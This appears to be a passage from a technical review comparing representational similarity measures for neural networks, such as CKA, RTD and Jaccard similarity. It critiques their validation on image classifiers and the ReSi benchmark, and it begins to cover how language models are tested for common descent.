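Some newer measures try to combine the fixed range of CKA with the multiple scales of topology. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) uses diffusion geometry, which describes a data set by a random walk from input to input. The walk is defined by a Markov matrix, which contains the probabilities of moving from one input to another in a single step, so each row adds up to 1.

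They show that CKA can be rewritten in terms of such matrices. Let S be the table of similarities for one layer and A its centered version. The Markov matrix is

P = J + αA,

where every entry of J is 1/n. The factor α is as large as possible while keeping every entry of P nonnegative by their construction. Each row of A adds up to zero, so each row of P adds up to 1. Centering P removes J again, and CKA ignores the factor α, so the score is the same as before.

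This form is useful because P can be raised to a power. The entries of Pᵗ are the probabilities of moving from one input to another in t steps, and a larger t gives a coarser view of the data. *Multi-scale CKA* compares Pᵗ for the two layers, and for t = 1 it equals ordinary CKA. Khandaita and Gerken describe the method as conceptually related to topological measures because both go beyond direct comparisons of pairs.

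For linear CKA, the relation is rather loose. Multiplying J by A gives zero, so

Pᵗ = J + αᵗAᵗ.

Raising A to the power t raises the variance of each principal component to the same power. Multi-scale CKA therefore gives the largest components more weight than ordinary CKA does, whereas the tree-based measures emphasize short connections. X and Y have only one component each, so their score is 0.83 for every t. For the square and its stretched version, the score is 0.71 at both t = 1 and t = 2. Changing the scale does not reveal the difference in clustering.

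A Gaussian kernel, the usual starting point in diffusion geometry, could change this because it makes the similarity of distant inputs almost zero. The random walk then moves mainly between neighbours and rarely crosses a wide gap, so its largest components can reflect clusters. Multi-scale CKA with such a kernel is a more plausible compromise between alignment and topology, but its result depends on the kernel's width as well as on t.

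Khandaita and Gerken also multiply the Markov matrices of several layers of one network and compare the product with that of another network. A step from input i to input j in this product goes through intermediate inputs, such as one close to i in the first layer and close to j in the second. Connections in the minimum graph can arise similarly, when a third input links two others by being close to one in w and to the other in w̃.

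The theory behind these products assumes that, apart from the content they share, the layers vary independently. Khandaita and Gerken acknowledge that this is an idealization, since consecutive layers are deterministic functions of one another. For some tasks they therefore choose layers some distance apart. They can't include arbitrarily many layers, because a product of many Markov matrices approaches a matrix whose rows are all the same, which contains no information about individual inputs.

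## Layers, training runs and predictions in image classifiers

Nobody knows in advance which clusters or loops a trained network's representations should have, whereas the shape of an artificial point cloud is known. Researchers therefore check similarity measures against facts they can establish independently, such as the classes a network predicts, the order of its layers, and the points where its architecture changes. Most of these checks use image classifiers, which take little enough compute to train many times.

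### Disagreement over the course of training

The *disagreement* of two classifiers is the share of inputs on which they predict different classes. It also applies to two versions of the same network saved at different epochs (passes through the training data). If a similarity measure captures something that affects the output, versions with less similar representations should usually disagree on more images.

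Barannikov and colleagues tested this in 2022 on VGG-11 and ResNet-20, two convolutional networks small by current standards. They followed each network across training epochs and correlated the scores with disagreement. CKA measures similarity rather than difference, so they used 1 − CKA.

| Network | Correlation of RTD with disagreement | Correlation of 1 − CKA with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
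| VGG-11 | 0.976 | 0.818 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.971 | 0.924 |

In their conference slides, they say RTD correlates "strikingly well" with disagreement between networks' predictions. This result has become one of the main arguments for RTD because it connects an abstract count of clusters and loops to the predictions a network makes.

### Why one path is weak evidence

During training, almost everything about a network moves toward its final state, including the predictions, the weights, the activations and the distances between inputs. Any score that also changes steadily during training will correlate with disagreement, whether or not it measures anything relevant to the predictions.

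Suppose we compare ten successive epochs with the final network, and disagreement falls by a fifth from each epoch to the next. A score that counts down by one per epoch would have a correlation of 0.96 with disagreement, although it contains no information about the network. Its rank correlation would be 1.

The gap between RTD and CKA is hard to interpret for the same reason. Ordinary correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight-line relationship with disagreement. In the same example, the cube of the disagreement correlates with the disagreement at only 0.93, and its sixth power at 0.81, even though either power determines the disagreement exactly. The correlations of 0.924 and 0.818 for 1 − CKA could therefore come from a curved relationship with disagreement rather than from insensitivity to the predictions.

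There is a specific reason to expect such a curve. CKA is the cosine of the angle θ between two tables of similarities, and for small angles

1 − CKA ≈ θ²/2.

When the remaining difference between two representations halves, 1 − CKA falls to about a quarter, while RTD-lite falls to about half because it adds up differences in length. Late in training, disagreement probably behaves more like RTD-lite, since the number of images that cross a class boundary is roughly proportional to how far the activations move. It would be fairer to compare RTD with the angle θ than with 1 − CKA, and computing θ takes one extra step.

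Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, say that a measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network does, and specific, meaning that it should not respond to changes that have no such effect. A training run is a poor test of specificity because both kinds of change happen together, so a measure that responded equally to both would still do well.

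A better test, even with saved epochs, would be to remove the general trend and check whether epochs with unusually high disagreement also have unusually high scores, or to compare many runs at the same epoch. Khandaita and Gerken describe *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, as using models that differ only in their training seed.

### Corrupted images

A comparison can also keep the network's weights fixed and change the images. Lowering a photograph's contrast, for example, changes the activations it produces. Each corrupted photograph has a known original, so their activations can be compared in pairs. As the corruption gets stronger, both the representation and the error rate should move further from their starting values.

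Barannikov and colleagues also applied RTD to such corruptions. The results, in their appendix, qualify the paper's main finding, because 1 − CKA often followed the error rate more closely than RTD did. Under changes of contrast, the correlation with the error rate was 0.998 for 1 − CKA and 0.937 for RTD.

Error rate and disagreement are different quantities. If a network misclassifies 10 percent of the original images and 30 percent of the corrupted ones, its predictions for the two sets may differ on anything from 20 to 40 percent of the images, depending on how far the errors overlap. A measure could therefore track one better than the other. But the appendix result isn't good evidence for CKA either, since again only one factor varies, corruption strength, and everything gets steadily worse as it increases. The slides' more modest statement that RTD "often outperforms" CKA, IMD and SVCCA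 fits the combined results better than a general claim of superiority.

Tulchinskii and colleagues ran a similar test on graph neural networks. They altered between 5 and 25 percent of the links in the data to mislead the networks, and compared the representations before and after each attack. RTD-lite, CKA and the other measures generally rose with the misclassification rate. The exception was GCN-SVD, a network designed to resist such attacks, where all the measures diverged from the misclassification rate when the attack came after training.

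They take this exception as a sign that the measures can reveal weaknesses that the misclassification rate does not show. This may be true, and earlier work had found a structural vulnerability in the same network. But if agreement and disagreement with the misclassification rate both support a measure, the test can't count against any measure. To show that the scores had revealed a weakness, one would have to use them to predict a failure that the misclassification rate did not predict, and then observe that failure.

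### Transfer and ensembles

The 2022 experiments also covered transfer learning, in which a network trained on CIFAR-100 is trained further on CIFAR-10, and two kinds of ensemble. An ensemble is a group of networks whose predictions are combined, usually by averaging.

The two applications differ in how much a representation measure can contribute. An ensemble improves on its members only if they make different mistakes, so its designer needs to know how much the members disagree. The easiest way to find out is to count their disagreements directly, which takes one pass through the images and no distance matrices. Even if RTD correlated perfectly with disagreement, it would take more computation than that count to serve the same purpose.

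Prediction disagreement is undefined for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, because the network chooses among a hundred classes before the transfer and ten different ones afterwards. RTD and CKA still apply, because the hidden layers can process the same photographs before and after. Both measures can also indicate which layers changed most, which comparing predictions cannot. Świder's comparison of pretrained and fine-tuned networks had the same purpose but used separate, unpaired barcodes.

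Networks can also make the same predictions with different representations, for example when the next layer's weights compensate for a stretch of the activations. Something similar seems to happen in practice. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared networks with different training histories, using prediction disagreement to measure differences in behaviour and 1 minus the average CKA of a convolutional and a fully connected layer to measure differences in representation. As its title states, the networks converged in behaviour but not in representation. A representation measure that always matched disagreement would not have detected the remaining difference in representation.

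### Maps of layers

A second kind of check uses the order of the layers. Researchers draw a grid with one cell for each pair of layers and colour each cell by how similar the two layers are. If both layers belong to the same network, the diagonal is uninformative because it compares each layer with itself. If the rows come from one training run and the columns from another, the diagonal shows whether the two runs produced similar representations at the same depth.

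Barannikov and colleagues obtained similar maps with RTD and CKA on small networks, but different ones on ResNet-50, a much deeper network trained on ImageNet-1k, which has a thousand classes. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, in four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3. The stages appear as squares of these sizes along the diagonal of the RTD map, and they are clearer there than in the CKA and SVCCA maps. According to the slides, the same is true for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional architecture.

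It is reasonable to look for the stages. Within a stage, each block adds its result to the previous block's output, so most of the activations carry over. Between stages, the network halves the height and width of its grid of activations and doubles the number of channels, the separate numbers it computes at each position. A flattened representation therefore shrinks from 802,816 entries at the end of the first stage to 100,352 at the end of the last.

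CKA can also detect this structure. Kornblith and colleagues found that, in a ResNet-62, layers at the same grid size were more similar to one another than to layers at other sizes. This was easiest to see after they separated the outputs of the blocks from the activations inside them. The claimed advantage of RTD on ResNet-50 is therefore that it shows the structure more clearly.

How clear a coloured map looks depends partly on how scores are mapped to colours. CKA has a fixed range and RTD doesn't, so the colours in an RTD map usually span whatever range the scores cover. Replacing 1 − CKA with the angle θ would also change the contrast between cells without changing their order.

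A comparison based on order alone would avoid this. The 16 blocks form 120 pairs, 27 of them within a stage, and one could count how often a pair within a stage is more similar than a pair from different stages. However, a measure that responded only to depth would also do well on that count, because blocks in the same stage tend to be close in depth. Comparing only neighbouring blocks is stricter. Of these 15 pairs, 12 are within a stage and 3 cross a boundary, and those 3 should be the least similar.

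Even a clear result would only confirm what the architecture already specifies. Maps are more useful when they show something unexpected that another method can confirm. Kornblith and colleagues did this with CKA. They repeated the layers of a small convolutional network up to eight times and found that in the deepest version, which was also less accurate, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. They then trained a simple classifier on each layer. Its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers were adding nothing. The squares in the ResNet-50 map come with no comparable check.

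### Matching layers across training runs

Kornblith and colleagues' sanity check tests whether a similarity measure matches each layer of one network to the layer at the same depth in another. It reduces a map of layer similarities to a single percentage, the share of layers matched correctly. Tulchinskii and colleagues repeated the check with the nine-layer All-CNN, trained on CIFAR-10 from ten different seeds. RTD and RTD-lite each matched layers correctly in 98 percent of cases, and CKA did so in 96 percent.

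The topological measures pass the check, but the check barely distinguishes them from CKA. Ten networks form 90 ordered pairs, which makes 810 matches for nine layers, so two percentage points correspond to about 16 matches. These matches aren't independent, since a single unusual network takes part in 18 of the 90 pairs. Kornblith and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out one network at a time to see how much the percentages changed. They reported 99.3 percent for linear CKA on a closely related architecture, so the details of the network and its training seem to matter more than the choice between RTD and CKA.

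The check was informative in 2019 because measures based on CCA failed it badly, but it barely distinguishes between measures that nearly always pass. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) shows the same limit for a measure that compares which small changes to an image two layers are sensitive to. This measure made the wrong layers look less similar than activation-based measures did, but it didn't consistently identify the right layer more often.

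A harder version can still distinguish between measures. The same work tested whether recordings from one mouse could be matched to recordings of the same visual area in other mice. CKA succeeded in 29 percent of cases and a measure based on sensitivity in 46 percent, compared with 17 percent by chance. In identifying the depth of a recording within one area, CKA was slightly ahead, with 48 percent against 47. Neither task involved topological measures, but tasks on which the best method succeeds about half the time would test them better than one where every measure scores above 95 percent.

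### Eight layers and ten seeds

Layer matching depends only on the most similar layer in each row of the map. Wang and Hu also examined the other cells. Their TinyCNN has eight convolutional layers, followed by a pooling step and a linear classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds, and each network exceeded 89 percent accuracy. They averaged the layer maps over all 45 pairs of networks, using 5,000 test images for most measures and 500 for RTD.

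With CKA, RSA and both versions of NTS, neighbouring layers were the most similar, and similarity declined smoothly with the distance between layers. The RTD family gave irregular maps, in which layer 1 could appear closer to layer 8 than layer 4 did, although layer 4 lies between them. RTD, RTD-lite and SRTD-lite gave consistent results, so neither the smaller sample for RTD nor the omission of loops explains the irregularity.

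Wang and Hu attribute it to the lack of normalization in these scores and to the 0.9 quantile. The growth of the scores with sample size can't be the reason here, because every cell of a map uses the same number of inputs. The more likely cause is the length of the trees. The tree of the minimum graph is never longer than the tree of either representation, and the tree of the maximum graph is never shorter, so

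RTD-lite ≥ |MST(w) − MST(w̃)| / 2 and SRTD-lite ≥ |MST(w) − MST(w̃)|.

Two layers whose trees differ in length after scaling must therefore receive a high score, even if exactly the same images are close together in both. Suppose that the scaled tree lengths of layers 1, 4 and 8 are 1,500, 2,500 and 1,000. SRTD-lite is then at least 1,500 between layers 4 and 8, but can be as low as 500 between layers 1 and 8. If tree length rises and then falls with depth, the map will contain the kind of inversion that Wang and Hu observed. Plotting the tree length of each layer would show whether this is the cause.

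It would also explain how RTD can match layers correctly even when its map is irregular. Layers at the same depth in two runs usually have similar neighbours and trees of similar length, so the diagonal cells remain the smallest. Differences in tree length mainly disturb the order of the cells away from the diagonal. The RTD and CKA maps from 2022 may have looked alike because the networks' tree lengths changed steadily with depth, but that would also need checking.

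A good measure doesn't have to show similarity declining smoothly as layers get farther apart. A network could spread its inputs out in the middle layers and draw them together again near the end, and a measure of spread should then rate the first and last layers as similar. In the ResNets that Kornblith and colleagues examined, even CKA gives a grid instead of a smooth decline because of the architecture. The smooth maps are easier to believe for TinyCNN, a plain chain of layers. CKA and NTS are better suited than the RTD family to judging how far apart two layers are in depth.

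### The break at the final pooling layer

The second finding from TinyCNN favours the topological measures. NTS and the RTD family show a sharp break at the final pooling layer, while CKA and RSA change smoothly there. Wang and Hu describe the break as "a functional shift missed by geometric analysis", in which the network goes from extracting local features to combining them over the whole image.

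Pooling has no learned weights. After layer 8, TinyCNN has a 6-by-6 grid with 64 channels, which makes 2,304 numbers for each image. Global average pooling replaces the 36 values of each channel with their mean and leaves 64 numbers. Its effect on the distances follows exactly. Let wᵢⱼ be the distance between images i and j before pooling and w̃ᵢⱼ the distance after it. Then

wᵢⱼ² = 36 w̃ᵢⱼ² + vᵢⱼ²,

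where vᵢⱼ is the distance that remains when one subtracts each channel's mean first. It measures how differently the two images distribute their features over the grid. Pooling removes this term and keeps the other.

The removed term has the largest effect on short distances. Suppose that it is about the same for all pairs of images, and that the images form ten equally distant classes:

| | Same class | Different classes |
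|---|---|---|
| 36 w̃² (kept by pooling) | 4 | 100 |
| v² (removed by pooling) | 96 | 96 |
| Distance before pooling | 10 | 14 |
| Distance after pooling, in the same units | 2 | 10 |

Two images of the same class are 71 percent as far apart as two images of different classes before pooling, and 20 percent as far apart after it. With 500 images in each class, the scaled length of the minimum spanning tree falls from about 3,570 to about 1,010, and SRTD-lite between the two layers is about 2,570. Linear CKA between them is 0.999 because the score depends almost entirely on the arrangement of the classes, which hasn't changed.

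NTS ignores the lengths, so its break must have another cause. In real images, vᵢⱼ² varies from pair to pair. If it varies by much more than the 4 units that pooling keeps for images of the same class, it largely determines which of these images are nearest neighbours before pooling. For example, two photographs of dogs may be neighbours because both dogs are on the left. Pooling removes the influence of position, so many images get new neighbours and the tree's edges change. RSA changes much less if the distances between classes keep their order, since pairs from different classes make up about 90 percent of all pairs.

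This account would explain everything Wang and Hu observed without requiring any change in what the network has learned about the classes. It is also consistent with a result from Kornblith and colleagues, who compared the pooling layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different initializations. Two such networks shared a subspace of about ten dimensions out of 64, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. If the class arrangement dominates CKA both before and after pooling, the CKA map should be smooth.

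Whether to call the break functional depends on how the representation is used. Pooling makes no class easier for TinyCNN's linear classifier to separate, because a linear classifier could produce exactly the same class scores from the activations before pooling by applying each channel's weight, divided by 36, at all 36 positions. But pooling substantially changes nearest-neighbour image retrieval, because a search before pooling returns images with a similar layout and a search afterwards returns images with similar content. The topological measures correctly detect this change in neighbourhoods, but the maps are not sufficient evidence of a shift in the network's function.

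Two controls could clarify how much of the break comes from the format of the activations. One is to average every convolutional layer over its grid before comparing it, as *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* did before computing CKA. If losing spatial detail causes the break, the pooled versions of the earlier layers should change smoothly into the final one. The other is to repeat the comparison on untrained networks, which also pool their activations. A break of similar size there would show that training isn't needed to produce it.

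## The ReSi benchmark: topological measures against 22 others

Most of the tests on image classifiers come from papers in which researchers introduced a new measure and chose how to test it. In *ReSi* (ICLR 2025), Max Klabunde, Tassilo Wald and four colleagues instead applied the same six tests to 24 measures. They call it the first comprehensive benchmark of representational similarity measures. Two of the measures, RTD and IMD, are topological. IMD compares how heat would spread through each point cloud.

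The benchmark covers 14 architectures and seven datasets. Four graph neural networks classify papers in citation networks or photographs linked by shared properties. Three language models (BERT, ALBERT and SmolLM2) classify sentences from film reviews by sentiment or decide whether one sentence follows from another. The other seven, from the ResNet, VGG and Vision Transformer families, classify images from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes.

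### How the tests work

Two of the tests take a network's predictions as the standard. For each architecture and dataset, the *ReSi* team generally trained ten models that differ only in their random seed, which gives 45 pairs. The first test asks whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy. The second asks whether they differ more in their individual outputs, since two models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. It measures this either by disagreement or by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) of the class probabilities p and q that two models assign to an input,

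JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2,

where H is the entropy. The JSD also registers changes in confidence that leave the predicted class the same. Both tests are scored by Spearman's rank correlation, with the sign arranged so that a higher score is better.

Three further tests use groups of five models that the team trained in deliberately different ways:

- *Label randomization.* The groups differ in the share of training labels that are random, so some models learn the classes and others have to memorize.
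- *Shortcuts.* The training data contain a hint about the correct class, such as a coloured dot in each photograph, and the groups differ in how often the hint is right.
- *Augmentation.* The groups differ in how much the training data are distorted, for example by noise added to images or by words swapped and deleted in sentences.

A measure should rate two models from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. The benchmark scores this by sorting all pairs from most to least similar and computing the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). At each point in the list, precision is the share of pairs so far that come from within a group, and recall is the share of all within-group pairs found so far. The area is 1 if all within-group pairs come before the others. For example, four models in two groups of two form six pairs, two of which are within-group. If those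 two rank first and third, the precisions at those places are 1 and 2/3, and the area, computed as their average, is 0.83.

A measure that assigns similarities at random scores about 0.29 with three groups of five models, because 30 of the 105 model pairs are within a group. With two groups of five, it scores about 0.44, because 20 of the 45 pairs are within a group.

The sixth test concerns the order of layers within one network. If layers j and k both lie between layers i and l, then j and k should be at least as similar as i and l. The score in the results below is the rank correlation between the similarity of two layers and their closeness in depth. The other tests use only the last hidden layer, because it is directly linked to the predictions.

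### One example from each domain

The paper illustrates its results with GraphSAGE on the Flickr photograph network, BERT on the SST2 film reviews, and ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100. Jaccard similarity, in the last column, compares each input's nearest neighbours.

| Test | Domain | RTD | IMD | CKA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Graphs | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
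| | Language | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| | Vision | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| Output difference (JSD) | Graphs | −0.14 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| | Language | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.47 | −0.32 | 0.54 |
| | Vision | −0.18 | −0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Label randomization | Graphs | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| | Language | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
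| | Vision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | Graphs | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| | Language | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| | Vision | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | Graphs | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| | Language | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| | Vision | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
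| Layer order | Graphs | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| | Language | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| | Vision | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

On BERT, RTD scores 0.27 for label randomization and 0.38 for augmentation, which is no better than guessing among the three groups in the first test and the two in the second. On the graph network and the image classifier, it separates groups and orders layers well but fails on output difference, with correlations of −0.14 and −0.18. These are too weak to show a reversed relationship. With 45 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and even that threshold is too lenient because each model appears in nine of the pairs.

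### Are these examples typical?

For output difference, the graph example is GraphSAGE on Flickr, which is the least favourable case for RTD. Of the ten combinations of graph architecture and dataset, it has the lowest RTD score and the highest CKA score. With the same architecture on the citation network Cora, RTD scores higher, at 0.49 against −0.03 for CKA. Across the ten combinations, each measure is ahead five times.

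The augmentation example for vision is also misleading, because the ranking of RTD and CKA reverses on another dataset. For ResNet-18, RTD scored 0.57 and CKA scored 0.90 on ImageNet-100, but on CIFAR-100 RTD scored 1.00 and CKA scored 0.45. RTD had the highest score, or tied for it, on all five architectures tested with CIFAR-100.

Averaging the detailed scores over all architectures and datasets gives a steadier picture:

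| Test | Domain | RTD | CKA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output difference (JSD) | Graphs | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| | Language | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| | Vision | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Augmentation | Graphs | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| | Language | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| | Vision | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Layer order | Graphs | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| | Language | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| | Vision | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

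(The augmentation averages leave out the Vision Transformers and ALBERT on the film reviews, because the accuracies of their groups were not clearly separated.)

RTD is weak on output difference, where CKA beats it in 20 of 30 combinations, and in most of the language tests. But on graphs and images, it orders layers about as well as CKA and recognizes augmentation somewhat better. The irregular layer maps that RTD produced for TinyCNN do not seem to be typical.

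The low scores for layer order in language depend on the choice of activations. BERT and ALBERT classify a text by a special token, CLS, at its start. When the ReSi team averaged the activations of all tokens instead, RTD's score on the film reviews rose from 0.39 to 0.94 for BERT and from 0.09 to 0.89 for ALBERT. One possible reason is that the test includes the embedding layer, before the first block, where the CLS token has the same activations for every text. The representation there is a single point, so RTD's quantile scaling would divide by zero or by a rounding error. This can't fully explain the low scores, since CKA is also undefined for a single point and still scored 0.96. Averaging over tokens did not improve RTD's scores for output difference or augmentation.

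### Recognizing groups by their spread

The other scores for ResNet-18 suggest that RTD's success with augmentation on CIFAR-100 has a simpler explanation than detecting which images a network groups together. IMD, which ignores the pairing of inputs, also scored 1.00, as did two plain statistics that ignore it too: the length of the average activation vector, and the average cosine similarity between each input's activation vector and that average. CKA, which does use the pairing, scored only 0.45.

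Training on noisy images apparently changes the overall spread of the point cloud, and models from the same group have similar spreads. RTD can detect this because a large difference in length between two minimum spanning trees is enough to give a high score.

If this is right, comparing two tree lengths would separate the groups almost as well as RTD does. Another check would be to shuffle the inputs of one representation before computing the score. If the groups remained separate, the pairing would have contributed little. RTD's result would still be valid after either outcome, since a difference in spread is a real difference between the groups, but it would provide little evidence of RTD's main advantage over separate barcodes.

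Label randomization on CIFAR-100 shows a similar pattern. For ResNet-18, RTD and the length of the average vector both scored 1.00, while CKA scored 0.45 and Jaccard similarity 0.42. This is plausible, because memorizing random labels does little to make two networks place the same images close together. The pattern doesn't extend to BERT, where RTD did not separate the randomized groups at all, while the average cosine similarity separated them almost perfectly, at 0.96.

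### The overall ranking

*ReSi* ranked all 24 measures on every combination of test, architecture and dataset. No measure ranked first everywhere. CKA was first in language but eighth in vision and eleventh on graphs. Jaccard similarity was the best overall in vision, and measures based on nearest neighbours did well on graphs.

The team also compared families of measures, using the categories in Klabunde and colleagues' survey. Three families did better overall: those that align one representation with the other, those that compare tables of similarities (including CKA and RSA), and those that compare neighbours. Topological measures, CCA measures and simple descriptive statistics did worse.

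This counts against using RTD as a general-purpose measure, but the family ranking is a crude summary. The topological family has only two members, and IMD was not designed for paired inputs. Ranks also exaggerate small gaps when many measures score almost perfectly. For example, RTD scored 0.98 in the shortcut test with ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100 but ranked sixteenth by the published, rounded scores, because 14 measures scored 1.00 and another scored 0.99.

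The ranking of measures also depends on how they are evaluated. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well similarity scores separate families of models. RSA did best, and even separated supervised from unsupervised versions of the same architecture, but it did not stand out in ReSi.

### Neighbours without lengths

Jaccard similarity is the most instructive comparison for RTD, since both depend heavily on short distances. For each input i, let N(i) be its k nearest neighbours in the first representation and Ñ(i) its k nearest neighbours in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours they have in common,

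Jaccard = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ Ñ(i)| / |N(i) ∪ Ñ(i)|.

For Jaccard similarity, ReSi uses k = 10 and finds neighbours by cosine similarity. The four-point examples X = (0, 1, 10, 11), Y = (0, 4, 7, 11) and Z = (0, 10, 1, 11) can be scored with k = 1 and ordinary distances. Inputs 1 and 4 each have the same nearest neighbour in X as in Y, but inputs 2 and 3 do not, so the score between X and Y is 0.5. No input has the same nearest neighbour in X and Z, or in Y and Z, so both those scores are 0. Jaccard similarity therefore places Y closer to X than to Z, as CKA does, while RTD places Y equally far from both.

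The Jaccard similarity score always lies between 0 and 1 and needs no quantile scaling. Every input has the same weight, so one that moves far away can't dominate the result. The chance level is about 0.001 for 5,000 inputs and ten neighbours. But Jaccard similarity misses anything beyond the neighbourhood. If two clusters of 50 inputs each move ten times further apart, every input keeps the same ten nearest neighbours and the score remains 1, whereas RTD reflects the wider gap.

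For output difference, the neighbours seem to matter more than the gaps. Jaccard similarity had a higher correlation than RTD in 20 of the 30 combinations and a lower one in nine. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) provides a little more evidence for this. It repeated an earlier CKA study of networks trained to withstand adversarial changes to their images, adding RTD, Jaccard similarity and a measure that rotates one cloud onto the other. All of them supported the earlier finding that such networks have similar representations. But when it separated ImageNet images on which two networks agreed from those on which they disagreed, Jaccard similarity was the only measure that was lower for the second set, and the difference was slight.

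The comparison in ReSi is not quite even, because ReSi computed RTD on ten random samples of 500 inputs but Jaccard similarity on the full set, which has 5,000 images for ImageNet-100. On average, only about one of an image's ten nearest neighbours there would be in the same sample. RTD may therefore have missed changes that it would detect on the full set.

### Why the correlation with disagreement disappears

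Barannikov and colleagues reported correlations of about 0.97 between RTD and disagreement, but in ReSi the correlation averages only 0.13 over the 14 combinations of image classifier and dataset. The average is 0.16 for CKA and 0.28 for Jaccard similarity. Both studies include VGG-11, for which the RTD correlation in ReSi is 0.27 on ImageNet-100 and 0.11 on CIFAR-100.

These results are compatible because the two experiments made different comparisons. The original experiment followed a network through training, while ReSi compares finished networks from different seeds, which tend to disagree with one another by similar amounts. The measure must therefore detect small differences between pairs, and a little noise is enough to hide them.

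Suppose a score equals the disagreement plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Along a training path, disagreement might have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the score's correlation with it would be 15/√(15² + 2²) = 0.99. If disagreement between finished networks has a standard deviation of only half a point, the correlation is 0.5/√(0.5² + 2²) = 0.24, even though the score is equally accurate.

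One combination in ReSi, the larger Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, supports this explanation. RTD's correlation with disagreement was 0.92, close to the original figures, while CKA reached 0.80 and Jaccard similarity 0.90. RTD also had a correlation of 0.93 with the difference in accuracy, so some of the ten runs probably ended up much more accurate than others, and most measures detect differences that large.

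The original experiment is relevant to tracking a network as it learns, but its near-perfect correlations don't carry over to choosing between fully trained networks, for either RTD or CKA. ReSi is the more relevant test for that choice.

### Settings and measures still to test

*ReSi* largely kept the recommended settings for each measure and did not study how other choices would affect the results, though it found that such choices can matter a great deal. Two of the alignment measures differ only in whether each representation is first scaled to the same overall size, yet they scored 0.49 and 0.86 on label randomization with BERT. RTD's 0.9 quantile is also a choice of scale, so a different quantile might change its ranking.

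The benchmark is also limited by its focus on the last hidden layer. Because a model's predictions follow directly from that layer's activations, the team can check that the model relies on a shortcut. But the benchmark doesn't show whether RTD would detect shortcuts or the effects of noisy training in earlier layers. The team also note that they can't fully control what a model learns, so two models from the same group may behave alike but work differently inside.

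Computation time also limited the tests. For BERT, one comparison took 287 seconds on average with RTD, 1.7 with Jaccard similarity and 0.1 with CKA. On ResNet-101, RTD was faster than CKA, taking 29 seconds to CKA's 110, probably because some of the comparisons involved very wide layers. These times come from different machines and are only rough. IMD was slower still on most architectures, and its layer-order results are missing for two of the language combinations because the computation took too long.

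RTD-lite would avoid much of this computation and could use all 5,000 ImageNet-100 images at once, which would make the comparison with Jaccard similarity fairer. ReSi does not include it, but the paper's description of RTD can be confusing because it defines RTD by differences in the number of connected components, which fits RTD-lite better. However, the team used the original implementations where possible, and running times of several minutes for samples of 500 inputs suggest that they computed the full version with loops.

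No ReSi scores for RTD-lite, SRTD or NTS seem to have appeared yet. Wang and Hu tested SRTD and NTS on synthetic data, convolutional layers and language models instead. NTS would be the most interesting addition, because it ignores the lengths of the trees and so could not separate groups merely by their spread. Khandaita and Gerken used ReSi in 2026 to test their own variants of CKA and of distance correlation, a related measure that compares centered tables of distances. They reported the best results so far for accuracy and output difference on both language and vision tasks. Some of their variants combine several layers of each network, so part of the improvement may come from information that is not in the last layer.

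## Language models: family resemblance and the inputs behind a difference

The language models in the ReSi benchmark were small, and the versions it compared differed only in their random seed or training data. With larger models, researchers often want to know whether one descends from another, for example to check whether a company has fine-tuned a published model and presented the result as its own. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed using CKA to detect this. They ran both models on the same 200 texts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and recorded the activations at each text's last token. Those activations can reflect the whole text because these models read from left to right. At layer 18, models derived from Meta's Llama-2-7b had an average CKA of 0.997 with it, while unrelated models averaged 0.22.

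Wang and Hu adapted this procedure to compare CKA with NTS, the rank correlation of distances or merge thresholds on the edges of two minimum spanning trees.

### Seventeen models

The study covered 17 models from families such as Llama, Qwen, InternLM, Baichuan and Mistral. The inputs were 1,000 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA and another 1,000 from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for hate speech research.

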